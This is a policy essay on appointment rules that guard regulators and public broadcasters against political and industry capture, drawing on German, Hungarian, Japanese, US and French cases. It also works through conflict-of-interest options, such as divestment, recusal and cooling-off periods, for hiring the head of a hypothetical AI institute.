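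The government advertises the post of chair, and a panel interviews the applicants and tells ministers which of them it considers fit for the job. Ministers then choose a candidate. A House of Commons committee questions the candidate in public but cannot block the appointment.

Richard Sharp became chair of the BBC through this procedure in 2021. He was a former banker who had donated to the Conservative Party and advised Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister. In January 2023 newspapers revealed that, while seeking the post, he had been involved in an attempt to help the prime minister, Boris Johnson, with his personal finances. The barrister Adam Heppinstall investigated for the Commissioner for Public Appointments and found that Sharp had broken the appointments code by not telling the panel two things. Before applying, he had told Johnson that he wanted the job. He had also told Johnson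 that he planned to introduce the head of the civil service to a businessman who was offering Johnson financial help. Sharp resigned in April 2023 and said that the breach was inadvertent.

Nobody showed that Sharp distorted the BBC's coverage, so the affair is poor evidence of political capture. But it reveals a weakness in open competitions. A panel can judge a candidate's ability from an application and an interview, but it depends on the candidate to disclose private dealings with the minister who will make the choice. In this case, the panel did not know about those dealings, although the minister's side did. Favouritism can also weaken a competition before the panel meets, because good candidates may not apply once the press has named the government's favourite.

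The charter expires at the end of 2027. The government opened its review in December 2025 with a green paper that raised the question of how much say ministers should have over the board.

### Germany's one-third cap

ZDF, a German national broadcaster, has two supervisory bodies. The Television Council sets programme guidelines and elects the director general, while the Administrative Council supervises the management and the budget. In 2009 the director general wanted to keep his editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, who had a reputation for resisting political pressure. He needed nine of the fourteen votes on the Administrative Council and didn't get them. Roland Koch, the Christian Democrat prime minister of Hesse and the council's deputy chair, led the opposition to Brender. The official reason for rejecting him was falling ratings.

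Two states with Social Democrat governments challenged ZDF's founding treaty in the Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014), the court counted the members of ZDF's two councils. The Television Council had 77 members. The 16 states sent one each, the federal government three, the political parties twelve and local government three, a total of 34, or 44 per cent. Electing a director general required three-fifths of the members, or 47 votes. The 34 could therefore block any candidate by voting together, since only 43 members remained. On the Administrative Council, six of the fourteen members came from governments. Together they could block any decision that required nine votes, since only eight members remained.

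The court ruled that state-linked members may hold no more than a third of the seats. With a three-fifths threshold, a cap just under two-fifths would have been enough to end their joint veto. The judges went further because of what they called "circles of friends", informal groups organized along party lines that settled decisions before the councils met. Since no law can effectively regulate such groups, the court wanted at least two members from outside politics for each one from inside it. It applied the same limit to committees, which often decide matters before the full council sees them.

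A cap's effectiveness depends on how it defines who counts toward it. The court asked whether a person holds political power or competes for an office that brings it. Under this test, ministers, members of parliament and mayors count, and so do party delegates, even though parties are not part of the state. Judges and university representatives do not count, even if the state pays their salaries. This test is more useful than party membership, which would exclude many people who have no political career to protect.

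The prime ministers of the states could pick 16 more members as they liked, to represent broad areas such as culture and science. Politicians therefore held or filled 50 of the 77 seats, almost two-thirds, and the court struck this arrangement down. For most of the seats that belonged to named associations, each association proposed three candidates. The court accepted a role for the prime ministers in filling these seats only if they normally kept to the lists and departed from them only for specific legal reasons. It also required the states to bar people with leading party posts from the non-political seats, to protect all members against dismissal without an important reason, and to publish basic information about the councils' work.

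The judges did not want politicians excluded altogether, because a council should bring together as many perspectives as possible and elected officials have one of them. Justice Paulus disagreed in a separate opinion, arguing that a broadcaster is supposed to monitor governments, so those governments should not sit on the body that supervises it. He noted that most of Germany's regional broadcasters manage without government members. He also doubted that a cap would break up the circles of friends. All but one member of the Television Council belonged to one of two circles, and the representatives of associations could not stand up to politicians whose help their associations needed.

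The states signed a new treaty in June 2015 (Moritz 2015), and the Television Council shrank to 60 members the following January. The one-third cap limited the members it covered to 20. The other 40 were four more than a three-fifths vote requires, so the capped members could not block one on their own. However, Paulus was right about the two circles, which backed rival candidates for director general in 2021.

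### Seats for civil society

Slovenia went further than Germany by removing parliament from appointments to the programme council of RTV Slovenija, the public broadcaster. Parliament had appointed 21 of the council's 29 members. Sixteen of those 21 nominally represented viewers and civil society, but members of parliament chose among the candidates. A 2022 law created a 17-member council in which staff elect six members and outside institutions, such as the Academy of Sciences and Arts, name the rest. The main opposition party, the conservative SDS, called this a political takeover and forced a referendum, which the government's side won in November 2022. The Constitutional Court then suspended parts of the law for several months, which delayed the new council.

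The opposition's complaint is hard to dismiss in principle, because a law that gives seats to civil society must say which organisations count, and the majority that passes the law makes that choice. The German court also saw a danger that a list fixed by statute becomes rigid over time and shuts out new or small groups, since the seat usually goes to the largest and oldest association in each field. It suggested that legislatures review the list at intervals or open some seats to applications.

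Hungary now faces both problems. Its 2026 media reform created an 18-member Public Service Council to write a charter for the public broadcaster. An annex to the law lists the bodies that fill the seats, including the historic churches, the Olympic Committee and the Rectors' Conference. A separate group of professional organisations helps to nominate media regulators, and the journalists' association MÚOSZ was left out of it. The governing party, Tisza, replied that the decision was not political and that the law required it, according to HVG's *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ* (2026). But Tisza had just written the law, so the legal requirement is weak evidence that the exclusion was not political.

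*On the Renewal of Media Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by the legal scholar Bernát Török, describes Hungary's Media Act of 1996 as a sincere attempt to involve civil society that ended as a "puppet show" directed by the political parties. In a 2015 opinion on Hungary, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended that the organisations that send members have no strong financial or institutional ties to the government. This test is hard to meet, since many associations rely partly on public grants.

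### How one party won every seat

Hungary's Media Act of 1996 gave each parliamentary group a nominee on the broadcasting regulator so that no party would dominate it. Török writes that this equality led instead to corrupt bargains, and that the system ended with the resignation of the regulator's chairman after the parties had divided national radio frequencies between them. OECD/IDI found similar deals on the boards of audit offices.

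In 2010 Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament and replaced the regulator with a five-member Media Council. The rules looked strict. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported at the time that parliament elected members by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms, that nobody could recall them or give them orders, and that they were expected to have no formal or informal ties to a party or the government. A later amendment ruled out re-election. On Gilardi's six questions about board members, these rules would get full marks on all but the choice of appointing authority, where election by parliament scores 0.5, for an average of 0.92.

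Yet every member was a Fidesz nominee. Media Landscapes' *Regulatory authorities* reports that the prime minister himself had appointed the council's first chair, Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament. Fidesz could get this result without breaking the two-thirds rule. According to Index (2019), a parliamentary committee chose the nominees, and each party's votes on it were in proportion to its seats. The committee had to agree unanimously in the first round, but if it failed to, a two-thirds vote was enough, and Fidesz could supply that alone.

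A supermajority rule works by requiring the government to win opposition votes for its appointees. Once the government has two-thirds of the votes on its own, the rule protects those appointees, because any later government also needs two-thirds to replace them. The nine-year terms made this worse because they outlasted two elections.

In 2019, after the terms of the first members of Hungary's Media Council had run out, Fidesz's members on the nominating committee proposed nobody and refused to vote, so the committee could reach neither unanimity nor two-thirds. A transitional clause kept the old members in office until parliament elected new ones, as Mérték's *Fidesz does not allow any opposition nominees to join the Media Council* (2019) describes. A supermajority rule with such a clause favors sitting members, because they stay in office whenever the committee deadlocks.

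The effects were hard to challenge in court. The Venice Commission observed in its 2015 opinion that control over the council, and through it over the broadcasters' money and staff, allowed covert intrusion into journalists' work. Judges can review an order or a fine, but this intrusion, the Commission wrote, "does not manifest itself as formalised orders and sanctions".

### Hungary since the 2026 election

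Reuters' *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026) reports that Tisza defeated Fidesz in April 2026 and won a constitutional majority of its own. Parliament passed the party's media bill in eleven days without public consultation. The law ended the terms of all Media Council members and the public broadcaster's executives, and replaced the broadcaster's institutional structure.

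According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026), the law also set up the nine-seat Independent Public Media Board, with three members from the governing party, three from the opposition and three from professional organisations. The board oversees the independence and finances of the public media, and Daily News Hungary reports that it also selects the heads of the two new companies. Appointments to the Media Council and to the companies' executive posts now follow open competitions.

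The governing party nominates only a third of the board and no party can fill a majority alone, which looks like a good answer to the failures of 1996 and 2010. But parliament still votes on every nominee. In August its culture committee rejected all three opposition candidates by seven votes to four (Simon, *„Filmszínház” a parlamentben*, 2026). On 8 September parliament elected the other six members. Márk Radnai, a Tisza politician, said his party could not support candidates who had taken an active part in sixteen years of propaganda (Népszava, *Megszavazta a parlament a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait*, 2026). On 2 November the committee heard three new candidates for the empty seats and approved one, from the small Christian Democratic party KDNP.

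The new Media Council has had similar trouble. In September parliament elected a media lawyer, Gábor Polyák, as chair, along with three Tisza nominees and one from the far-right party Mi Hazánk. When the Mi Hazánk member resigned after becoming a deputy leader of his party, parliament elected his replacement by 189 votes to one. On the same day it rejected the Fidesz nominee by 131 to 52 and the KDNP nominee by 127 to 53, both for the second time (Benics, *A Mi Hazánk jelöltjét beválasztották a Médiatanácsba*, 2026). Another Fidesz candidate, a university lecturer, failed in committee on 23 November, with four votes for, four against and three abstentions (Gondola, *Nem támogatták a Fidesz jelöltjét a médiatanácsba*, 2026).

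Whatever Tisza's motives, the law lets the governing majority decide which of its critics may watch over it. Tisza has accepted some opposition nominees, and a party that ran a propaganda operation for sixteen years may well be offering candidates who took part in it. That explanation is harder to apply to a lecturer who spoke to the committee about media literacy. In *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, Serdült (2026) warned in June that the structure could support independent public media but left rules open to abuse, so much would depend on the will of those in power.

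Under the German judgment's rule for associations, a politician may reject a group's candidate only in exceptional cases and for specific legal reasons. Hungary could apply the same rule to opposition nominees and seat them automatically if parliament gives no such reason by a deadline.

### A nine-seat board under three rules

Suppose a parliament has 300 members and must fill a nine-seat board. Under the first rule, a simple majority of parliament elects each board member. Under the second, each board member needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, or 200 votes. Under the third, the government, the opposition and professional organisations fill three seats each, with no vote in parliament.

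| Rule | Government has 165 seats (55%) | Government has 201 seats (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Fills all 9 | Fills all 9 |
| Two-thirds majority | Needs 35 opposition votes for each seat | Fills all 9 |
| Divided seats, no veto | Fills 3 | Fills 3 |

The two-thirds rule matters only in the first column, where its effect depends on how the parties bargain. If they choose people whom both sides trust, the government may get no loyalists on the board. If they divide the seats in proportion to their strength, the government's 55 per cent share gives it five of the nine seats, so it still controls the board.

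A two-thirds requirement is weaker if it counts only the members present. Hungary's old rule did this, according to *The Media Council*, a page by NMHH, the regulator. Under such a rule, a government with 165 of 300 seats could win alone if 53 opposition members stayed away, because 165 is just over two-thirds of the 247 present. An opposition that walked out in protest could therefore let the government choose the whole board.

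If parliament can veto nominees for the divided seats, as in Hungary, a government with 165 votes can reject every opposition nominee and leave the board with six members. The government's three members then need only one ally among the professionals to reach a majority of four, instead of the two they would need to reach five on a full board of nine.

Either government could also change the rule itself if an ordinary law creates the board, because 151 votes are enough to abolish the opposition's seats. If changing the law takes a two-thirds majority, the larger government can still do it. Only something outside parliament's control, such as Germany's constitutional court or, for members of the European Union, European law, can stop a party that strong.

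### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act has applied across the European Union since August 2025. Article 5 requires member states to choose the heads of public broadcasters through open and transparent procedures, using criteria the state has set in advance. Their terms must be long enough to ensure they are independent in practice. A state may allow early dismissal only in exceptional cases where a head no longer meets the conditions for the job, and that person must receive notice, reasons and the chance to challenge the decision in court.

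These rules cover the people who manage a broadcaster but do not specify who should sit on the supervisory council that appoints them. A government could therefore run a flawless competition and still have a council of its allies pick the winner. For media regulators, which often have powers over public broadcasters, the act and an older directive require independence from government and clear procedures for appointment and dismissal, but neither specifies who should make the appointments.

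Reporters Without Borders found in July 2025 that public media were under political pressure in more than half of member states, according to Agence Europe's *Public media are under political pressure*. Some countries have since changed their rules. Estonia, for example, now requires experts to hold a majority on its broadcaster's council. But Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, reported in 2026 that implementation of the act had stalled in most member states.

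Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened a case against Hungary on 11 December 2025, four months after the act took effect, partly over its public media and media regulator, according to International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2025). Orbán's government had already asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act. In March 2026, a Romanian media union asked the Commission to act against Romania as well. In French-speaking Belgium, the media regulator could not investigate complaints about a minister's remarks on the public broadcaster because legislators had not finished giving it that authority, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission checking compliance with EU media freedom law*.

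Hungary's new law will test how strictly the Commission reads Article 5. The International Press Institute welcomed the law in June 2026 as apparently in line with key parts of the act. But the law removed all the broadcaster's executives at once, while Article 5 permits early dismissal only when an individual no longer meets the conditions for the job. If the Commission accepts the mass removal as necessary to undo political capture, a future government may claim the same exception.

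## Who is eligible: expertise and conflicts of interest at nuclear regulators

Most of the people who best understand a technical industry have worked in it. A law that keeps them out of the body overseeing that industry reduces the risk of industry capture, but it can make political capture easier because a larger share of the remaining candidates have government ties. Suppose 50 people could run a nuclear regulator. Thirty have worked for reactor companies, ten are academics, and ten are civil servants or ministers' advisers. Excluding the thirty from industry raises the share with government ties from a fifth to half. If the academics don't want the job, only candidates with government ties are left.

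### Separating regulation from promotion

Nuclear regulation dealt with conflicts of interest between organisations before those of individuals. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished it and split its work between a research agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split separated the functions more than the people, since the U.S. Code's *§ 5841. Establishment and transfers* let the president move members of the old commission to the new one, even if that broke the new limit on members from one party. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, came from the old commission.

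Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence and resources, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It sets no rules about who may run the regulator or where they may have worked before.

Japan was a party to the treaty while its main nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, parliament set up an independent commission to investigate. According to *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗 (Akahata), the commission found that the regulators and the companies had swapped roles and that the regulators had become "captives" of the utilities. The commission blamed this partly on the regulators'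 lack of expertise, which left them dependent on what the companies told them. Excluding people from industry would not have fixed that lack of expertise and might have made it worse.

The commission recommended that the new regulator be independent of the ministries that promote nuclear power, of the operators and of politics, according to a 2026 progress report by Japan's Cabinet Office. The commission also proposed that a third party draw up a long list of candidates for the regulator's board and that parliament make the final choice from that list. The government did not adopt this proposal, so the prime minister kept control of nominations. In response to the proposal, the progress report quotes the article of the law under which the prime minister chooses the members and parliament consents.

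### Three sets of rules

The table compares the statutes of the NRC, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and France's nuclear safety authority (ASNR). ASNR began work in January 2025, after the old regulator merged with its technical institute.

| | US: NRC | Japan: NRA | France: ASNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Who chooses | President, with Senate confirmation | Prime minister, with the consent of both houses | President names 3, including the chair; the heads of the two chambers name 1 each |
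| Term | 5 years, renewable | 5 years, renewable | 6 years, not renewable |
| Party limits | At most 3 from one party | No party office or active politics while serving | No elected office while serving |
| Expertise | No requirement | Knowledge and experience of nuclear safety | Competence in nuclear safety or radiation protection |
| Current industry ties | No other business or job | No job with an operator or its trade body | No other job |
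| Past industry ties | No bar | No bar in the statute; a three-year bar in government rules of 2012 | No bar, but members sit out cases involving recent employers |

None of the three statutes excludes someone for having worked in the industry. Article 7 of Japan's founding Act, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) publishes in English, disqualifies people who currently run or work for a nuclear company or one of its associations, so a utility executive could qualify the day after resigning. The bar on recent ties that people often associate with Japan comes from rules that the government adopted in July 2012. According to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*, these excluded anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years or had received more than a set amount from any one operator. The Act does not require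 later cabinets to follow these rules.

The NRC's statute limits party membership most strictly but doesn't require commissioners to know anything about nuclear power. The limit applies to the commissioners' own party membership, so a single president can appoint all five as long as some belong to another party or to none. The American Nuclear Society's *The NRC* incorrectly describes it as a cap on how many commissioners one party can appoint.

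Congress set stricter rules for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. The U.S. Code's *§ 2286. Establishment* requires its members to be respected experts in nuclear safety and to have no significant financial relationship with the department. The expertise test gives the Senate a ground for rejecting a party loyalist, and the ban on financial ties covers the organisation the board inspects.

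### The dispute over Satoru Tanaka

In May 2014 the Japanese government nominated Satoru Tanaka, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tokyo, to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). All 48 of the country's reactors were shut down, and the NRA was deciding which could restart. The Japan Times' *NRA doesn't need yes man* (2014) objected to his close ties with the companies, officials and academics who had promoted nuclear power.

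*Independence of Japan's nuclear regulator questioned after shakeup*, by Saito and Hamada, documents the payments to Tanaka. Between the 2004 and 2010 financial years, he received 6 million yen (about $58,500 at the time) for research from a power company and two nuclear equipment businesses. For the year to March 2012, he disclosed 1.1 million yen from a reactor maker and an engineering firm, and at least 500,000 yen from a foundation set up by the predecessor of Tepco, Fukushima's operator.

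The earlier payments fell outside the three-year window, while most of the final year fell inside it. But the 2012 rules, as Eco-Business reported them, limited payments from any one nuclear operator, and a foundation or reactor maker is not obviously an operator. Whether Tanaka met the rules therefore depended on how broadly one defined the industry. Conflict-of-interest rules often have this weakness, because money can reach an expert through a foundation, a supplier or a university department.

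Tanaka's defenders replied that any nuclear expert in Japan would have received industry money. The NRA's first five commissioners are some evidence against that claim, because their industry ties were weaker than Tanaka's. None had received research funds from a utility or plant operator in the three years before appointment, though one had received about 1.5 million yen from a maker of nuclear fuel.

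Parliament's consent made little difference. The two houses approved Tanaka on 10 and 11 June, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2014). The first commissioners had taken office without consent, under an exception in the Act, and parliament approved them only in February 2013 (Japan Press Weekly, *Diet approves personnel proposal for NRA*, 2013).

Opponents were at least as worried about the departure of Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose demands had delayed restarts and who stepped down in the same reshuffle. The government said that he wanted to go, while an anti-nuclear campaigner said that removing him was the main purpose. An eligibility rule can exclude a candidate with disqualifying ties, but it cannot make a government keep an expert without such ties whom it finds inconvenient.

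### Japan's rule against going back

Japan also bars NRA staff from transferring to ministries that promote nuclear power, under what it calls the no-return rule. This protects against political as well as industry influence, because an official who hopes to return to the economy ministry has a reason to please it.

Akahata reports that the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) asked the prime minister in June 2026 to relax the rule, citing advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When parliament debated the rule in 2012, the government wanted it to cover only senior officials. The LDP, then in opposition, was among the parties that insisted on covering everyone, and it had more reason to fear a captured regulator when it was out of power. A party submitted another proposal in July that would keep the restriction for senior officials and ease it for younger and mid-career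 staff, according to a summary by JAIF, the nuclear industry's forum.

There is a case for relaxing the rule, because it narrows the careers of people the regulator needs to recruit. The IAEA's experts advised Japan to allow more staff mobility and more flexible hiring so that the NRA could keep its expertise. But according to the Cabinet Office report, the NRA had filled 94.6 per cent of its posts in January 2026 and had hired 23 people with outside work experience in the current financial year. The rule has evidently not prevented the agency from filling most of its posts, although these figures don't measure the quality of the people it deterred. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told parliament that changing the rule would raise concerns about independence and needed careful thought.

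### The United States and France

American law has no rule on past employment, so the chairman of the NRC can come straight from the industry. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, spent many years on the commission's staff and then became a vice-president at Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors. Under Japan's 2012 rules he would have had to wait three years after leaving the company. His career is also a good argument against such rules, because few people have experience of reactor licensing at both a regulator and an operator.

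The same law allows the appointment of people with strong political ties. Gregory Jaczko, a physicist, joined the NRC in 2005 after working for Senator Harry Reid, who was fighting a plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in his home state of Nevada. Jaczko agreed to stay out of decisions about Yucca Mountain for his first year. In 2010, as chairman, he told staff to start closing down their review of the site. He may have had good reasons, and the Obama administration had already tried to withdraw the application. But the one-year recusal was of little use, because the decision that mattered came five years after he joined. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that presidents have long used appointments to the NRC to pursue policy goals, including stricter rules.

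The NRC can partly make up for a lack of expertise among its commissioners by seeking outside advice, including from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. In November 2026 the NRC announced that it would focus the panel's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, to help meet the licensing deadlines in a presidential order. The panel's own chairman expressed support in the announcement, which Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had published a letter to Nieh that included a question about the panel's part in 27 rule changes under the same order. If the commissioners get less outside advice, their own ability to judge a safety case matters more.

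France handles past employment through recusal, meaning that a member takes no part in a decision where they have a conflict of interest. A 2017 law on independent authorities keeps members out of cases involving any organisation where they have held a post in the previous three years. This rule can keep members from using their expertise where it would be most useful, as it has with Pierre-Marie Abadie, the first president of the nuclear regulator ASNR. Until November 2024 he ran Andra, the state agency for radioactive waste, which ASNR oversees. He must therefore stay out of decisions about Andra until late 2027, a period that covers much of the review of its planned deep repository, one of the largest cases before the regulator.

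### Whether a person's background changes decisions

All these rules assume that where people have worked affects what they decide. The best-known evidence comes from central banks. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) compares the career histories of governors in many countries with changes in financial regulation. Over an average term, governors who had worked in the financial sector deregulated about three times as much as those who had not.

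This large difference has more than one explanation. A former banker may sympathise with banks, understand better which rules are useless, or hope to return to a bank. A government that already plans to deregulate may also choose a banker to do it, in which case some of the deregulation would have happened under any governor. This last explanation matters most here because it would make the governor's industry background a tool of the government's policy. Deregulation is also not in itself a sign of capture, since some financial rules of the 1970s and 1980s deserved to be removed.

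Regulators' future jobs may matter as much as their past ones. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes mixed evidence on how these jobs affect regulators. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for being competent rather than lenient. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join the industry become more supportive of it in their final year in office. Both findings could apply to the same commissioner, who might build a reputation for toughness over four years and then become more supportive of the industry in the fifth, while looking for a job.

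Expertise also seems to offer some protection against political appointments, since doctorates were rarer among the central bank governors whom Bolhuis and colleagues classed as political. This suggests that governments often give up some expertise when they choose for loyalty. Requiring a doctorate still might not keep allies out, because a government can usually find an ally who has one.

### One candidate for an AI institute

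The dilemma is worse in AI than in nuclear power. According to von Knebel, the expertise needed to govern the most advanced systems is almost entirely inside the companies that build them, and regulators struggle to match their pay. Nuclear engineers can also learn their trade in universities, navies and public laboratories, but few institutions outside the AI companies can afford to train a frontier model. Using outside advisers creates the same conflict. When the European Union assembled 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI, only four were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". A rule against hiring former company staff would exclude many of the best candidates, such as Collin Burns, whom the US government dropped over his past at Anthropic.

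Suppose a government wants an engineer called Dahl to run its AI institute. She spent six years testing models at a company called Larkfield, left fourteen months ago and still owns $4 million of its shares. The institute runs 60 tests a year, 12 of them on Larkfield's models.

A permanent ban on former nuclear company staff would be easy to enforce and would leave no doubt about appointees' loyalties, but it would exclude most candidates. It would also give a minister a respectable reason to reject a former employee whose views the minister disliked. Japan's statutory bar covers only current employment, so it would allow former staff to be appointed.

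If the law required a *cooling-off period* of three years away from the industry, she would have to wait another 22 months. By then her knowledge of how companies train and test models would be three years old, which is a much greater loss in AI than in nuclear power, where reactors run for decades. A cooling-off period after she leaves the institute would instead stop her from negotiating a job with a company while she is testing its models. The evidence about commissioners' final year supports this, but the restriction may also deter people from applying.

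*Divestment*, or selling the shares, removes her clearest motive to favour Larkfield without reducing her expertise. However, if Larkfield is not listed on a stock exchange, she may need its permission to sell, and the company could then delay her appointment or do her a favour by arranging a buyer. The law could prevent this by letting her give up the shares in return for government compensation. Selling them would not end her friendships at Larkfield or change the assumptions she picked up there.

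Under *recusal*, the candidate would take the job now but stay out of the 12 tests of Larkfield's models, which make up a fifth of the institute's work. But Larkfield also gains when a rival fails a test, and a change in the testing method affects every company. A strict recusal rule would therefore keep her out of almost all her work, and a looser rule would miss much of the conflict. Someone else must also decide the Larkfield cases, and if that is her deputy, he will know what she thinks of the company.

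Recusal works better on a board, because the remaining members can still decide the case. The NRC has five members and needs three for a quorum, so two can sit out. If three had come from the same company, the board could not decide anything about that company. An AI board that relies on recusal therefore needs members from different AI companies, as well as some who have never worked for one.

The most sensible course for Dahl is probably to sell the shares before she starts, stay out of Larkfield's cases for two or three years, and accept a cooling-off period when she leaves. The institute would get her expertise while it is still current. The Tanaka case suggests putting these conditions in the statute and defining the industry broadly enough to include foundations and suppliers.

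These rules would not exclude her rival, Fenn, a computer scientist who has spent the past three years advising the minister on AI policy. He has never worked for an AI company and owns no shares in one, so he passes every test that Dahl might fail. The nuclear statutes would also allow his appointment. Japan's ban on political activity and France's ban on elected office apply only to serving members, and the American party limit would exclude him only if his party already held three seats.

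A legislature could close this gap by treating recent work for a minister or a party like recent work for a company. Germany's constitutional court required something similar when it told the states to bar people with leading party posts from the non-political seats on ZDF's councils. Under a three-year cooling-off period that covered both kinds of work, Dahl would have to wait 22 months and Fenn, who still works for the minister, the full three years.

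## Term length, staggered terms and party balance

If a minister gets her adviser appointed to a seven-member AI board, the other six members can still outvote him. The danger is that a government will appoint four such allies, a majority, before it leaves office. Staggered terms slow this down because they end in different years, so seats fall vacant one by one.

### How long a majority takes

On a board with n seats and evenly staggered terms of L years, one seat falls vacant every L/n years, so an executive fills nT/L seats in T years and a majority of m seats in mL/n years. For the Federal Reserve Board, which has seven seats and 14-year terms, a majority takes 4 × 14 / 7, or eight years. The formula assumes that every member serves a full term and every nominee wins approval.

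| Body | Seats | Term | One vacancy every | Seats filled in four years | Time to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 2 | 8 years |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 5 | 5 years | 1 year | 4 | 3 years |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 5 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 | 4.2 years |

Adding seats hardly changes how long a president needs to appoint a majority of a board. With evenly staggered terms, it takes 60 per cent of a term on a five-seat board and 57 per cent on a seven-seat board. The length of the term matters much more. To stop a president from appointing a majority of a five-seat board within four years, terms must be longer than 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7 years. The FTC's seven-year terms are just long enough, but the NRC's five-year terms are too short.

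The actual wait can be shorter than the formula gives, because the formula is for an executive who takes office just after a vacancy has been filled. One term on the Federal Reserve Board expires on 31 January of each even-numbered year, and presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years. A president inaugurated in 2029 would therefore fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, and have a majority after seven years.

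Long terms can make political capture worse if they aren't staggered, as at Hungary's Media Council, where all the nine-year terms began together. Staggered terms also fail to protect a body if the executive can dismiss the members it inherits. Since *Slaughter*, US presidents can do this at most commissions, though not at the Federal Reserve.

### What early departures do to the arithmetic

Few Federal Reserve governors serve close to a full 14-year term. The Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present* lists every governor's dates of service. The 28 periods of service that have both begun and ended since the start of 1990 lasted 4.7 years on average, and the longest, Lael Brainard's, lasted 8.7 years.

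With the 4.7-year average in place of 14 years, the formula gives a majority after 2.7 years. This estimate is too short, partly because the average leaves out governors who are still serving, including Jerome Powell, who joined in 2012. The formula also assumes that members leave in the order they arrived, but some who leave early are the president's own appointees.

A more direct test is to count from the dates how long each president took to have four of his own first-time appointees on the board together. Bill Clinton took 4.8 years, George W. Bush 1.5, Barack Obama 3.3, Donald Trump 3.9 in his first term, and Joe Biden 2.6. The average is a little over three years, and four of the five presidents reached that number of appointees in their first term. Early departures have therefore removed more than half of the eight years' protection that the statute seems to offer.

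The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, gives several reasons for the short stays. Most governors inherit the remainder of someone else's term. Many are academics who can leave their universities for only two or three years without losing tenure. The chair and vice chair also have separate four-year appointments, and by custom they leave the board when these end. Janet Yellen's term as a governor ran until 2024, but she promised to resign when Powell replaced her as chair in February 2018. According to Brookings, another think tank, the departures around that time left Trump with four of the seven seats to fill. He did not have four appointees in place until December 2020.

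A president who has appointed most of a board's members does not necessarily control it. Obama made Powell a Fed governor and Trump made him chair, and Powell later resisted Trump's demands for lower interest rates. But if a president does choose governors for loyalty, 14-year terms do much less to stop him when governors leave after five years than they would if governors served them in full.

### Single terms

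Staggering terms limits how many people a government can appoint, but it does nothing about the pressure on members who want to be reappointed. The simplest remedy is to forbid a second term. The European Union's treaties do this for the six members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, who serve a single eight-year term. A member who raises interest rates before an election may annoy every government in the euro area, but they cannot respond by refusing to reappoint that member. Such refusals are the most common kind of political departure in Hanretty and Koop's data.

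Members of the bank's first board served terms of different lengths to start the staggering. The vice-president got four years and the other members between five and eight. If all six had served eight years from 1998, their terms would all have ended in 2006.

Even a single term can end early if the member chooses to leave. Wim Duisenberg, the first president of the European Central Bank, had an eight-year term, but France wanted the job for Jean-Claude Trichet. Duisenberg told the governments in 1998 that he would not serve the full term, insisting that the decision was his own, and Trichet succeeded him in 2003. The ban on second terms also does not cover the governors of the national central banks, who hold most of the votes on interest rates. Their terms must last at least five years, but countries may make them renewable.

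The main drawback of banning renewal is that members have less experience. On an evenly staggered board, the average member is halfway through their total time in office. That is four years if everyone serves a single eight-year term, and eight if everyone serves two. A longer single term restores some of the lost experience, but it also keeps a poor choice in office for longer. A ban on renewal removes the reward for good work along with the reward for obedience, and it makes members think about their next employer sooner. If that employer is likely to be a company the body oversees, the ban reduces the risk of political capture but increases the risk of capture by industry. A cooling-off period can limit the risk of industry capture.

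A Federal Reserve governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, but one who finished someone else's term can then receive a full one. Alan Greenspan stayed on the board for more than 18 years this way. Powell, Michelle Bowman and Lisa Cook all began with part of a term and needed a president to reappoint them within about two years, which creates the incentive to please the president that single terms are meant to remove. A law could instead give every replacement a full term, but each early departure would disturb the even spacing of terms, and several seats might eventually fall vacant in the same year.

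### The change of chair in 2026

Jerome Powell's four-year term as Federal Reserve chair ended on 15 May 2026, but his term as a governor runs until 31 January 2028. Giving the chair a short term within a longer term as governor lets each president choose the board's leader without also choosing its members. It also means everyone knows when the chair will be most exposed to pressure.

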